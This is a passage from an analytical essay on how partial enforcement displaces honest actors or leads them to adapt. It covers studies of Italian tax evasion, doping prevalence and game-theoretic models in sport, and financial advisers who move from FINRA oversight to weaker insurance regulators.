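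Competitors lost significant revenue and became less productive, and they passed some of the loss on to their workers. Productivity also fell across the economy, partly because more labour and capital ended up in less productive firms. Di Marzio and colleagues report the same results in a 2025 version. The competitors' losses suggest that much of the bunching was evasion, because competitors should have gained customers if the bunching firms had merely been turning work away.

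This is much better evidence of displacement than the Czech surveys, but it is evidence that competitors shrink, not that they close. The study's abstract lists losses in revenue, productivity and workers' pay, and doesn't mention closures. Some of these losses might come from a legal tax break rather than evasion, because honest small firms that qualify for a more generous tax regime can also undercut their competitors.

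*The efficiency costs of tax enforcement* argues that if evaders keep producing as before, evasion mostly moves income to them and does little damage to efficiency. That may be true of the evaders' own production, but the argument leaves out the sales that evaders take from more efficient rivals, which cause the displacement loss.

### The cost to a whole economy

*Tax evasion, firm dynamics and growth* (Bobbio, 2016) estimates what evasion costs Italy as a whole. In the model, a firm's chance of being audited rises with its size. Italian evidence supports this. In a World Bank survey cited by Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), 9.9% of firms with fewer than 20 employees reported a tax inspection in the previous year, compared with 18% of firms with more than 100.

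Small evaders in the model therefore have a reason to stay small. They innovate less because a new product might make them grow, and growth would attract tax inspectors. Competition from evaders reduces what honest firms can earn from a new product, so honest firms also innovate less and can become less productive as a result.

Bobbio fitted the model to data on Italian firms from 1995 to 2006, when labour productivity grew by 0.9% a year in Italy, 2.4% in France and 2.5% in Germany. In the model, full tax enforcement raises Italian growth to 1.1% a year. Productivity would be about 2% higher after ten years, a worthwhile gain that closes only a small part of the gap with France and Germany.

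The effects on the firms themselves are larger. In Bobbio's model, full enforcement makes the average firm 25% larger and, as mentioned earlier, raises the market share of the more productive firms by almost eight points. Small firms innovate at more than twice the rate, and many of the weakest ones close.

Bobbio considers the growth estimate conservative. If spending on innovation were slightly more effective than the model assumes, evasion would reduce annual growth by nearly 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.2. But the model cannot confirm that evasion discourages firms from growing, because it assumes this and then calculates the size of the effect. Italian firms also have other reasons to stay small. Miglino and Roma estimate that outgrowing simplified bookkeeping and quarterly VAT payments costs a small firm 4% to 5% of its value added. If rules like these explain much of why firms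 stay small, Bobbio's model could overstate the benefit of enforcement.

A newer model suggests that enforcement could also help some weak firms. In *Tax evasion and the productivity distribution* (Menoncin, Modena and Regis, 2026), less productive firms evade a larger share of their taxes, which lets them build up capital at the expense of more productive ones. In the model, ending evasion raises overall productivity by about 1%. But the government also borrows less, which makes capital cheaper and allows some weak firms that previously could not afford to produce to enter the market. If public debt stayed the same, the gain would be four times as large.

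### Who gets the money that evaders save

A firm that evades tax does not necessarily keep all the money it saves. In *Tax evasion, market adjustments, and income distribution*, a 2020 article for the research digest IZA World of Labor, Alm and Kasper argue that workers and capital move into trades where evasion is easy. The extra competition lowers prices and wages there, so evaders gain less and customers get part of the saving.

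In *How Do Tax Evasion Opportunities Affect Prices?*, Doerrenberg and Duncan (2025) tested the effect in a laboratory. They set up 16 markets, each with five buyers and five sellers who traded an imaginary good for real money over 27 rounds. Sellers owed a tax of 10 units of experimental currency on each sale. In eight of the markets, a computer deducted the tax automatically. In the other eight, sellers reported their own sales and faced a 10% chance of an audit. If an audit uncovered a hidden sale, the seller paid the tax plus an equal fine, so hiding a sale saved 10 units and cost 2 on average.

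Prices were lower in the markets where sellers could evade the tax. Doerrenberg and Duncan then ran markets in which nobody could cheat but an automatic credit lowered the tax to what evaders had been paying on average. Prices there tended to be lower still, although the difference was not always precisely estimated. Evaders apparently passed on less of their saving to buyers than sellers who received an equivalent legal tax cut, perhaps because they wanted compensation for the risk and discomfort of cheating.

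When a firm that evades tax cuts its prices, it keeps less of the money it saves but does more harm to honest competitors. Suppose a roofer saves €200 on a job by evading tax and charges €150 less. The evader keeps only €50, but an honest roofer must give up €150 to match the price or lose the job. If competition among evaders pushes the price down by the full €200, they gain nothing from evasion and the honest roofer earns €200 less on every job. The evaders then have less money to expand, but honest roofers are under more pressure to leave the trade or start evading tax.

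The experiment could not show this pressure, because in each market either all the sellers could evade or none could, and no seller could go out of business.

### Which firms close when enforcement improves

If evasion keeps weak firms in business, better enforcement should force some of them to close, as it does in Bobbio's model. Pessina measured closures after Italy's 2015 reform to reduce VAT evasion. Before the reform, a firm selling to a government body received the price plus VAT and was supposed to pass the tax on. The reform made many government bodies send the VAT straight to the tax office.

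A simplified example shows why this hurt honest firms as well as evaders. Suppose VAT is 20%, and a furniture maker buys wood for €60,000 and sells desks to a ministry for €100,000, both before tax. Before the reform, the ministry paid the firm €120,000, including €20,000 in VAT. The firm had already paid €12,000 in VAT to its suppliers and owed the state the other €8,000, which a dishonest firm might keep.

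After the reform, the ministry pays the firm only €100,000. A dishonest firm can no longer keep the €8,000. But both honest and dishonest firms must now wait for the state to credit them the €12,000 they paid their suppliers. They can ask for a refund, but this brings extra checks and delays, and more than 90% of Italian firms that are owed VAT carry the credit forward instead.

Pessina compared firms that had sold a lot to the affected government bodies with firms that had sold them less, using a sample from Lombardy, Lazio and Campania for 2014 to 2016. On average, the reform raised a firm's chance of closing by 1.1 percentage points and reduced its reported sales by 2.2%. Small firms fared worst, while large ones seem to have been unaffected.

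Business also became more concentrated in the markets that the reform affected most. A standard index of concentration rose by 40 points for every ten percentage points of extra exposure. This is a modest change, similar to going from 25 equal-sized firms to about 23.

The firms that closed in Pessina's study were not necessarily evaders. Small firms are both more likely to evade and less able to borrow, so some may have closed because they could no longer evade, and others because they ran short of cash. To separate the two, a researcher would need to know which firms had evaded before the reform and track them separately from the honest firms. Without that, we cannot tell from the closures whether better enforcement reverses displacement or adds to the burden on small honest firms.

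Fear of harming honest firms has also stopped an enforcement measure altogether. In 2006 the United States approved a plan to withhold 3% of payments to government contractors as an advance on their income tax. Businesses complained about the effect on their cash flow, and Congress repealed the plan in 2011, before it took effect.

Counting closures also misses firms that never open. *Tax Evasion, Corruption and Market Entry* (2015) presents a model in which firms must bribe officials to enter a market. If the bribes stay the same, stricter tax enforcement reduces evasion but typically also reduces the number of firms that enter.

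### When auditors cannot keep up

Evasion can also spread among firms that stay in business, and competition may encourage this. *Tax Evasion and Competition* (Goerke and Runkel, 2007) presents a model in which evasion can increase when it becomes cheaper for new firms to enter a market. Limits on how many audits a tax office can carry out can also spread evasion, because each firm that cheats makes cheating a little safer for others.

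Suppose a local office can carry out 50 audits a year and receives 500 suspicious returns, so each has a 10% chance of being audited. If the number of suspicious returns doubles, the chance falls to 5%. Take a firm like those in the earlier example, with a compliance cost of 30 and a possible fine of 100, and suppose its distaste for cheating is worth 22. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine of 10 plus the distaste comes to 32, which is more than the cost of complying, so the firm complies. At 5%, the total is 27, so the firm cheats because other firms' cheating has lowered its risk, even though its distaste for cheating hasn't changed.

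In *The tax evasion social multiplier*, Galbiati and Zanella estimated the strength of this effect from audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals in Italy. If taxpayers acted independently, their individual differences would largely cancel out within a big group, and average evasion would be similar across groups. The averages differ more if taxpayers in a group all respond to how busy the local auditors are. Galbiati and Zanella used this extra variation to measure how much taxpayers affect one another. The method depends on ruling out other things that taxpayers in a group have in common, such as a local recession.

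The estimated multiplier is about 3, so if some outside change leads taxpayers to hide €100 more on average, the final increase is about €300. It is as if the first €100 led to another €67 of hidden income, which led to another €44, and so on. The same feedback should work in reverse, so a measure that directly reduced hidden income by €100 would eventually reduce it by about €300.

Galbiati and Zanella describe this as a short-run effect, which lasts only until the tax office adjusts its auditing resources. In the example, if the office doubled its audits to 100, the chance of detection would return to 10% and the firm would go back to paying its taxes.

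## Doping and the athletes who stay, cheat or quit

Tax records can show that a firm closed, but they rarely show whether its owner was honest or why the owner gave up. Researchers can ask athletes directly whether they cheated and why they quit. Sport is also a clear case of partial enforcement, because one list of banned drugs covers most elite competitors but many who break the rules are never caught.

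### The doping game

Suppose two equally good runners, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both dope or both stay clean. A runner who dopes alone wins 90% of the time. Doping lowers a runner's payoff by 15, which accounts for money, health risks and guilt. Each cell of the table gives A's expected payoff and then B's.

| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
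| **A stays clean** | 50, 50 | 10, 75 |
| **A dopes** | 75, 10 | 35, 35 |

A does better by doping whatever B does, getting 75 instead of 50 if B is clean and 35 instead of 10 if B dopes. B faces the same choice, so both dope and get 35 each, although they would have got 50 each in a clean race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A runner who refuses to dope against a doped rival expects 10, and would do better to leave for any job worth more than that.

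In *Would relaxation of the anti-doping rule lead to Red Queen effects?*, Kayser and de Block (2020) dispute the assumption that everyone would be better off in a clean contest. They argue that drugs affect people differently, much as training does. In one experiment they cite, a 20-week exercise programme raised aerobic capacity by 19% on average, but about 5% of participants gained little or nothing and another 5% gained around 40%. If B responded so well to a drug that B beat a doped A 75% of the time, B would get 60 when both doped and only 50 in a clean race, so an athlete like B has a reason to oppose better testing.

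### Unequal talent and unreliable tests

*The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) shows that the game also changes when one athlete is more talented. Suppose the favourite wins 80% of clean races, a lone doper always wins, and doping costs 45. Being the only doper then raises the favourite's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and the underdog's by 80.

The underdog now gains from doping only if the favourite is clean. Against a doped favourite, doping lifts the underdog's chance of winning from 0 to 20%, which is not worth 45. The favourite gains from doping only if the underdog dopes, because doping then lifts the favourite's chance from 0 to 80%. No pair of fixed choices suits them both, so each chooses at random whether to dope. With these numbers, Berentsen's formulas give a doping probability of 58% for the favourite and 42% for the underdog. The favourite then wins 73% of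 the time, down from 80% in a clean sport.

Both athletes are also worse off. The favourite's expected payoff falls from 80 to about 47, and the underdog's from 20 to about 8. Doping can therefore drive out less talented athletes as well as more honest ones, because an underdog who could earn 10 elsewhere would compete in a clean sport but quit this one, whether or not they object to doping.

Drug tests can make this worse because clean athletes sometimes fail them. Take a weaker underdog, who wins 5% of clean races but 95% when only they dope, at a cost of 5. Suppose a test catches 10% of dopers and wrongly fails 1% of clean athletes, and that anyone who fails loses the race and pays a fine. The fine has to be about 830 to deter this underdog from doping. But a clean underdog would then expect to lose 8.3 in fines and win only 5.9, so competing honestly would no longer be worthwhile.

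Berentsen's solution is to punish winners more heavily than losers. If only winners who fail the test are fined, a clean underdog is unlikely to pay because he seldom wins, while a doped underdog wins often and is much more likely to pay. In this example, a fine of about 790 is enough to deter doping and costs the clean underdog only 0.4 on average.

### How many athletes dope

Between 0.7% and 1.2% of official doping tests come back positive, according to *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025). The true rate of doping must be higher, since laboratories can detect many drugs only briefly and some not at all. Anti-doping organisations can store samples for up to ten years and test them again with better methods. The paper cites a count of 134 doping violations that changed the medal results at Summer Olympics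 from 1968 to 2012, and retesting uncovered 57% of them.

Anonymous surveys give much higher figures, but researchers disagree about how much higher. The most disputed figures come from two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. In the main survey, described by Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. Only the athlete knew which question they had answered, so a "yes" did not reveal whether they had doped.

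Researchers can still work out the overall rate. Suppose 900 athletes take part. About a third of them, 300, get the harmless question, and about 150 of those say yes. If 420 athletes say yes in total, the other 270 must be admitting to doping. They come from the 600 who got the doping question, so the estimated rate is 45%.

An estimated 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. After testing how far lying and guessing might have distorted the results, the researchers concluded that the true figures were at least 30% and 45%. Official tests at the same events were positive for only 0.5% and 3.6%, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

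This kind of survey, called randomised response, works only if people follow the instructions. Someone who taps an answer at random says yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 10% of athletes dope and 30% of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 22%. Dopers who say no because they distrust the survey pull the estimate down.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports a second survey from the same two events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so the average count should have been 2 if nobody doped and higher if anyone did. The averages were 1.80 and 1.95, which, taken literally, would imply a negative doping rate.

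Some athletes must therefore have reported too few true statements. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that these athletes did so on purpose, and estimated that 21.2% and 10.6% had doped. Ulrich and colleagues replied that the athletes had to keep count in their heads and may have missed some true statements by accident. If so, the same answers imply much more doping.

| Source of the estimate | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
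|---|---|---|
| Official tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| One of two questions (Ulrich and colleagues) | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting, if some athletes lie (Petróczi and colleagues) | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting, if some lie or lose count (Ulrich and colleagues) | at least 36.7% | at least 39.9% |

Ulrich and colleagues have one strong argument for the higher figures. Both surveys at the Pan-Arab Games also covered dietary supplements. The two-question survey put use at about 70%, in line with other research on elite athletes, while the counting survey, as Petróczi and colleagues analysed it, put it at 8.6%. If the counting survey missed most supplement users, it probably missed many dopers too.

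The higher figures are also questionable. Most other surveys of this type put doping among elite athletes below 25%, though Ulrich and colleagues point out that many of them covered less competitive events. Petróczi and colleagues cite a later study that used both methods on the same people. The two-question method put past-year doping at 55.4% and the counting method at 12.8%, so much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

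The newest overall estimate is closer to the lower figures. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, pooled 34 studies and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year, with a margin of error from 8.9% to 21.1%. Four of its authors also wrote *Hidden figures*. The competitive group includes regional and schoolboy athletes, so the result is weak evidence about doping among finalists at a world championship. In the studies that checked, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the survey instructions.

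In *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024), Davoren, Rulison and colleagues avoided complicated instructions by asking athletes directly. They surveyed 1,398 American athletes in 2020, most of whom had competed at the Olympics, the Paralympics or a world championship. Between 6.5% and 9.2% admitted breaking the rules in the past year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. The most common offence was using cannabis around the time of a competition, which 4.2% admitted. Only 2.9% reported using drugs or methods that athletes use mainly to cheat.

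Direct questions probably miss some dopers, because answering "yes" means admitting to doping. Even so, the US Anti-Doping Agency sanctioned only about 1% of the athletes it tested in 2021, so these answers imply roughly seven to nine rule-breakers for every athlete punished. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years. Nobody knows the true rate of doping at the top of any sport, but the estimates from all of these surveys are well above the rate of positive tests.

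### Did clean athletes leave?

The rate of doping can rise because clean athletes start doping (adaptation) or because they quit (exit). Suppose 20 out of 100 athletes dope. If another 20 start, the rate rises to 40%. If instead 50 clean athletes quit, the rate also rises to 40%, because 20 of the remaining 50 dope. A survey of the athletes who remain would give the same rate in both cases, so a high rate does not show that clean athletes left.

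There is better evidence that dopers displace clean athletes. In *Racing Clean in a Tainted World*, Shelley, Thrower and Petróczi (2021) counted 108 medals in Olympic track events from 800 metres to the marathon between 2008 and 2016. Athletes who served a doping ban at some point in their careers won 15 of them.

Shelley and colleagues also interviewed 11 British distance runners, none of whom had ever received a doping sanction. One narrowly missed an Olympic final behind a rival the runner believed was doping. This runner estimated that other people's doping had cost them six figures in total, including a worse sponsorship contract and lost appearance fees. Another missed a global medal behind an athlete who later served a ban. A third blamed years of injuries on training too hard to keep up with rivals who, it later seemed, were using drugs. Such losses leave a clean athlete with less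 money or a weaker body for the next season, which makes further losses more likely.

Shelley and colleagues recruited only runners who had reached a global final, so the 11 could not include clean runners who quit before reaching one. The interviews show that some clean athletes make considerable sacrifices to carry on, but not how many quit. Three of the 11 had retired, and one runner wondered whether it would have been better to stick with "a proper job".

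A few professional cyclists are known to have left over doping. Scott Mercier, an American, gave up his place on the US Postal team after the 1997 season and later said he had left rather than follow its drug programme. The French rider Christophe Bassons spoke openly about doping during the 1999 Tour de France, dropped out after Lance Armstrong and other riders turned on him, and retired two years later. These cases cannot show how common such departures are, partly because a clean rider who keeps losing to dopers may leave for what looks like an ordinary reason, such as poor results or the lack of a new contract.

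The US Anti-Doping Agency's 2012 decision on the US Postal team contains more evidence of adaptation. One rider, David Zabriskie, had vowed never to take drugs after growing up with a father who was addicted to them. He testified that he gave in after the team's director and doctor pressed him to use EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. But the agency relied mainly on riders who had stayed and doped, so we can learn little about those who left from its evidence or from the British interviews.

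Veltmaat, Dreiskämper and colleagues interviewed 60 elite athletes from 13 countries for *Context matters* (2023). The athletes strongly opposed doping but did not think dopers always had different values from clean athletes. Many believed the wrong combination of pressures could lead anyone to dope. If they are right, doping in elite sport results more from athletes adapting to these pressures than from honest athletes quitting. However, the athletes were mostly judging others, since the researchers did not ask them whether they had doped.

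### How doping becomes normal in a team

In *Riding High* (2012), the economist Holger Strulik models how such pressure builds up. Athletes in his model weigh their peers' opinion of them as well as what they stand to win. Peers disapprove of doping less if more of them have doped in the past, much as taxpayers may feel less guilty about evasion when it seems common.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, doping is worth 25 to every rider in a team, as in the first table, before counting teammates' disapproval. Disapproval reduces that value by 50 if none of the team doped last season, by nothing if all of them did, and by a proportionate amount in between. If 40% doped last season, the reduction is 30, so riders are worse off doping and the team becomes clean. If 60% doped, the reduction is only 20, and everyone dopes. Two teams with similar riders and the same drugs and tests can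 therefore end up with one clean and the other doping.

In such a model, a short crackdown can have a lasting effect. If it cuts the share of dopers from 60% to 40%, doping keeps falling after the extra testing stops. Doping could also spread through a clean team if it signed enough riders who already dope.

The British runners' accounts fit this pattern. Several said they never considered doping because their coaches and others around them condemned it so strongly. One thought the people around Russian athletes must have told them that everyone in elite sport doped. Athletes who stay clean can also face disapproval, as Bassons did in 1999, which gives them a reason to leave even if they can still win.

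### The Enhanced Games

The first Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, openly encouraged athletes to use performance-enhancing drugs. Leaving to compete there is a form of regulatory leakage, but it might help ordinary competitions, because the athletes who leave no longer displace clean ones.

This works only if the athletes who move are the ones who want to dope. Some were, including the American swimmer Cody Miller, who trained in Abu Dhabi while using performance-enhancing drugs and then raced in Las Vegas (Pelshaw, 2026, *ESPN's E60 Documentary Examines The Enhanced Games And The Impact Of PEDs*). But another American swimmer, Hunter Armstrong, raced there clean. He told Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, that eight national-team swimmers, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, had since asked how to enter the next Enhanced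 Games.

Money may explain athletes' interest in the Enhanced Games better than drugs do. *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026) reports that the organisers promised to pay every competitor. Only one world record fell, but the athletes took home "life-changing paychecks" (Murphy, 2026, *The Enhanced Games is betting big on steroids*). So an athlete's move to a competition with lax rules is weak evidence that they wanted lax rules. If ordinary swimming pays badly enough, it can lose clean swimmers as well as those who want to dope.

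### Publishing the tests that find nothing

The organisers of a sport run the drug tests, but they also have a business that a doping scandal can badly damage. After the scandals of 2006 and 2007, several sponsors left professional cycling. A German public broadcaster's share of viewers for the Tour de France fell from 13% in 2008 to about 9% in 2009, and the broadcaster later stopped showing the race.

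Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2014), in *Nobody's Innocent*, argue that customers who leave after a doping scandal can increase doping. Their model has an athlete, an organiser and a customer, who stands for spectators, sponsors and broadcasters. The athlete decides whether to dope, the organiser decides whether to run serious tests, and the customer then stays or leaves. Customers hear about positive tests but not negative ones, so when there is no scandal, they cannot tell whether the athletes were clean or the organiser did not test seriously.

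In the paper's numerical example, an organiser who catches a doper gets a payoff of 8 if customers stay and 4 if they leave, while one who ignores the doper gets 5. If customers never leave, the organiser tests some of the time and a quarter of athletes dope. If customers leave after every scandal, the organiser prefers not to test, and every athlete dopes.

Somewhat fewer athletes dope if customers realise that a sport without scandals may have poor testing. In that version 59% still dope, which is more than if customers did not care.

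Buechel and colleagues therefore propose that sports publish negative tests as well as positive ones, so that customers can see whether a sport tests its athletes and leave if it doesn't. An organiser with clean athletes gets a payoff of 6 if it tests them and 7 if it saves the expense, but only 3 if it doesn't test and customers leave. Testing is the better choice if there is at least a one-in-four chance that customers would leave an untested sport. Athletes who expect serious tests then stay clean.

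But publication alone is not enough if customers keep watching whether or not anyone tests, because the organiser still saves money by not testing and the athletes still dope. Buechel and colleagues conclude that customers would have to insist on tests. That is a lot to ask of spectators who enjoy the racing, although a large sponsor might be able to insist for them. Buechel and colleagues also suggest that an independent agency could rate each sport's testing, so that customers need not interpret the raw data.

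Such a rating would have to cover the quality of the tests as well as their number. One of the British runners, a European medallist, recalled only four or five tests in a career. Another said the testers were easy to predict because they tended to turn up three times in the week after a good race. Publishing every negative test would show how rarely the first runner was tested, but it could make the second runner's testing look more rigorous than it was.

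## Financial advisers and lenders who move to weaker regulators

Researchers rarely know whether an athlete who moves to a laxer competition was doping beforehand, but they have much better records for American financial advisers. A public database called BrokerCheck lists where each broker has worked and any recorded misconduct, and it usually keeps the entry for ten years after the broker leaves the industry. Researchers can use it to see who broke the rules, who lost a job and where they went next.

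The database belongs to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that polices brokers with the authority of Congress.

### Fired and rehired

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied all 1.2 million advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. Many entries in the database don't imply wrongdoing, so they counted only six of its 23 categories, including criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. By this measure, 7% of advisers had a misconduct record. The median settlement with a customer was $40,000.

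At least a quarter of the advisers with records had offended more than once. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new offence, even compared with colleagues in the same firm, place and year. Because a record is a fairly good sign of how an adviser will behave, researchers can use it to study where careless advisers go.

Employers do punish misconduct. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, while 19% of other advisers leave theirs in a typical year. But 44% of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year. So out of 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 50 keep their jobs, 22 find new ones and 28 are still out of the industry a year later.

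The firms that hire these advisers tend to pay less and to employ more people with misconduct records, and they are less likely to fire someone for a new offence. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". At the brokerage Oppenheimer & Co., more than one in seven advisers had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Advisers were more than twice as likely to offend if their firm's executives had records.

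Matching by itself only changes which firms the careless advisers work for, not how careless the industry is. However, it weakens the punishment for misconduct, since an adviser who expects another firm to hire them has less to fear from being fired. It could also lead to adaptation, because earlier research cited by Egan and colleagues found that fraud spreads between brokerage firms through people's career networks. A firm that hires several offenders may therefore end up with more than it hired. AI researchers may also sort themselves between careful and careless employers, but no public database records their conduct.

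### Why careful and careless firms can coexist

Anyone can look up an adviser's record for free, but Egan and colleagues suggest that many customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Some firms with bad records can then specialise in these customers, while other firms use a clean reputation to attract better-informed ones.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms compete for 100 clients. A careful firm earns $1,000 from each client, and a careless one earns $2,000 by selling products with high hidden fees. Clients who check records hire only careful firms, so they hire neither if both are careless. The other clients split evenly between the two firms.

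| Clients who check | Careful firm earns | Careless firm earns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $55,000 | $90,000 | The careful firm becomes careless |
| 40 | $70,000 | $60,000 | Neither firm changes |
| 70 | $85,000 | $30,000 | The careless firm becomes careful |

If 40 of 100 clients check, the careful firm gets those 40 and half of the other 60. It earns $1,000 from each of its 70 clients, or $70,000 in total. The careless firm gets the remaining 30 clients but earns twice as much from each, or $60,000. If the careless firm reformed, the two would split the clients evenly and it would earn only $50,000. If the careful firm became careless, it would lose the 40 clients who check and earn $60,000 from its other 30. Both firms therefore stay as they are.

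If only 10 clients check public records, the careful firm could raise its earnings from $55,000 to $90,000 by copying its careless rival. If 70 check, the careless firm could raise its earnings from $30,000 to $50,000 by becoming careful. Public records can therefore protect careful firms, but only if enough clients check them.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Misconduct is more common at firms that advise ordinary households than at firms with wealthy or institutional clients, and in counties with many elderly or less educated residents. In counties with both low incomes and few college graduates, 1.07% of advisers commit misconduct each year, slightly more than the 0.90% in counties that rank high on both. But misconduct is also more common in wealthy counties, perhaps because there is more money to take, and Egan and colleagues call the geographic results inconclusive.

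### Keeping the other licence

Some of the 28 advisers who seemed to have left the industry may still have been giving financial advice. BrokerCheck covers people registered as brokers, but other regulators license people who do similar work.

Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, matched about 1.2 million current and former brokers with these other regulators' lists. Between 2010 and 2020, 395,887 people left FINRA's supervision. About 34% of them still held a licence to give financial advice, mostly as investment advisers or insurance agents.

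Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2024) explain in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* that the rules for these jobs differ considerably. Investment advisers answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, or to a state if their firm is small, while insurance agents answer only to the states.

| | Brokers | Investment advisers | Insurance agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regulator | FINRA | SEC or a state | State insurance departments |
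| Duty to the client | Act in the client's best interest | Put the client's interests first | Usually, recommend suitable products |
| Enforcement | FINRA inspects over half of firms a year | SEC inspected about 15% of its advisers in 2019 | States act against between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 agents a year |
| Public misconduct record | National | National | None nationally |

FINRA also punishes brokerage firms that fail to supervise their staff. Insurance agents often sell for many companies at once, and those companies are rarely responsible for what the agents do.

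The jobs overlap because of annuities, contracts that pay the buyer an income, usually in retirement. The payout often depends on the stock market, so an annuity can be as risky and confusing as an investment fund. In 2009 the SEC decided to regulate one common type, the indexed annuity. The insurance industry persuaded Congress to block this in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, so the states kept control.

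A broker who loses the right to sell shares can still sell retirement products. FINRA barred one Florida broker in 2008, alleging that he had sent clients false statements after losing their money. A federal regulator fined him $150,000 in 2010 and banned him from commodities trading. He had been licensed in insurance since 1978, and in 2022 he still had five types of state insurance licence.

This route attracts people with bad records. In the 2022 study, 7.35% of FINRA brokers had a misconduct record, compared with 16.17% of people who had left FINRA but remained insurance agents. The implied rate among people who gave up every kind of licence was only about 5%, lower than among the brokers who stayed.

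More than 90% of the advisers who left FINRA but continued to give advice already had the second licence, so for most of them the cost of moving (m in the earlier model) was close to zero.

The movers' later conduct depends heavily on their past. This table shows the percentage of people with new misconduct each year.

| | No serious misconduct before | Serious misconduct before |
|---|---|---|
| Still a FINRA broker | 0.36% | 2.00% |
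| Left FINRA, now an insurance agent | 0.24% | 2.64% |

People who move with a clean record seem no more dangerous than those who stay, but those who move with a serious offence on their record offend somewhat more often than similar people who stay. This difference doesn't prove that weak supervision made them worse, because those who left already had more offences on average.

The rate for insurance agents may be an underestimate. Former brokers must report new offences to FINRA for only about two years after leaving, unless they commit another one. Honda (2025) finds that adviser misconduct usually comes to light after a delay, so some offences from those two years probably never reach the database. Honigsberg and colleagues found similar patterns, however, when they looked only at the two-year window.

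### Two rules to push out high-risk brokers

In 2018 and 2019 FINRA proposed two rules that would make brokers with bad records expensive to employ. The first would require a firm to consult FINRA before hiring a high-risk broker, and the firm might also need FINRA's formal approval, which is slow and costly to get. A broker counted as high-risk after a criminal conviction or guilty plea, or after two events within five years such as a fine or customer settlement of at least $15,000. The second rule could require a firm with many such brokers to set money aside to pay customers who won claims against it. FINRA adopted both rules in 2021, but some firms had already begun firing high-risk brokers.

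Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, identified 4,062 targeted brokers in 2018, about 0.6% of all brokers. They compared each with colleagues in the same firm, county and year who did not meet the definition, and checked whether the gap in departures grew after the first proposal. A bad year for the firm or the local economy would affect both groups, so it should not distort the comparison.

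Before 2018, high-risk brokers with insurance licences were about 4 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to leave FINRA in any year. After 2018 the gap grew by roughly 2 points. It was widest in 2019, at nearly 7.5 points in a separate comparison among brokers with insurance licences. High-risk brokers without an insurance licence seemed no more likely to leave than before.

Honigsberg and colleagues conclude that the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave, and that 98% of those who left were still registered as insurance agents in 2022. If so, the proposals mainly moved high-risk brokers to a weaker regulator, though both numbers should be treated with some caution.

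Thousands of people may have left, but the estimates suggest that the rules pushed out only hundreds. Even if all 4,062 targeted brokers had held insurance licences, an increase of 2 percentage points would mean about 80 extra departures a year. The peak increase, 7.5 points in 2019, would mean about 300.

The 98% figure is also surprisingly high. According to the study, none of the high-risk brokers who left FINRA after 2018 had left financial services by 2022, although some would normally have retired, died or changed careers. Among all brokers who left FINRA between 2012 and 2022, only about 27% were still registered with another regulator.

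The likely explanation is how the sample was built. According to a note in the study, its main data cover only people who were still registered somewhere in 2022, so anyone who had given up every licence by then would be missing. The study's totals support this reading. About 457,000 people left FINRA in ten years, or roughly 6% of brokers a year, but the yearly rate in the study's statistical analysis is below 1%. The 98% therefore probably means that nearly all the high-risk brokers who stayed in finance had insurance licences.

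If so, the rules may have worked better than they appear to. A high-risk broker without an insurance licence who left finance altogether would be missing from the data, so the study could not detect the result FINRA wanted. The same gap affects its finding that brokers with insurance licences are 10 to 20 times more likely than those with no second licence to leave FINRA after serious misconduct. The study is still good evidence that leakage happened, because departures of people with insurance licences rose just when the rules appeared, but it is weak evidence of how much leakage reduced the rules' effect.

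### What the movers sell, and where they go

Few former brokers who move to insurance seem to sell car insurance, where their move could be harmless. About 92% of them have a licence to sell annuities, while fewer than 15% can sell home or car insurance. Honigsberg and colleagues checked the online profiles of 100 of them and found that at least 60 were selling insurance products. For most of the others, it was unclear.

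About 76% also have a state licence for variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments behind them. But federal law treats these annuities as securities, so an agent usually needs a securities licence as well. A broker who leaves FINRA therefore probably loses the right to sell some of the riskiest products, even with the state licence.

The study used complaints from Texas, where the state publishes them, to test whether offenders continue to offend. Insurance agents with past misconduct, as brokers or as agents, were more than 12 times as likely to have new misconduct as the average agent. The 2024 draft put this figure at about 25, so its size is uncertain. Fewer than one Texas agent in 1,000 had new misconduct each year. The analysis covers all insurance agents in the state and does not report separate results for the brokers whom FINRA's rules had pushed out.

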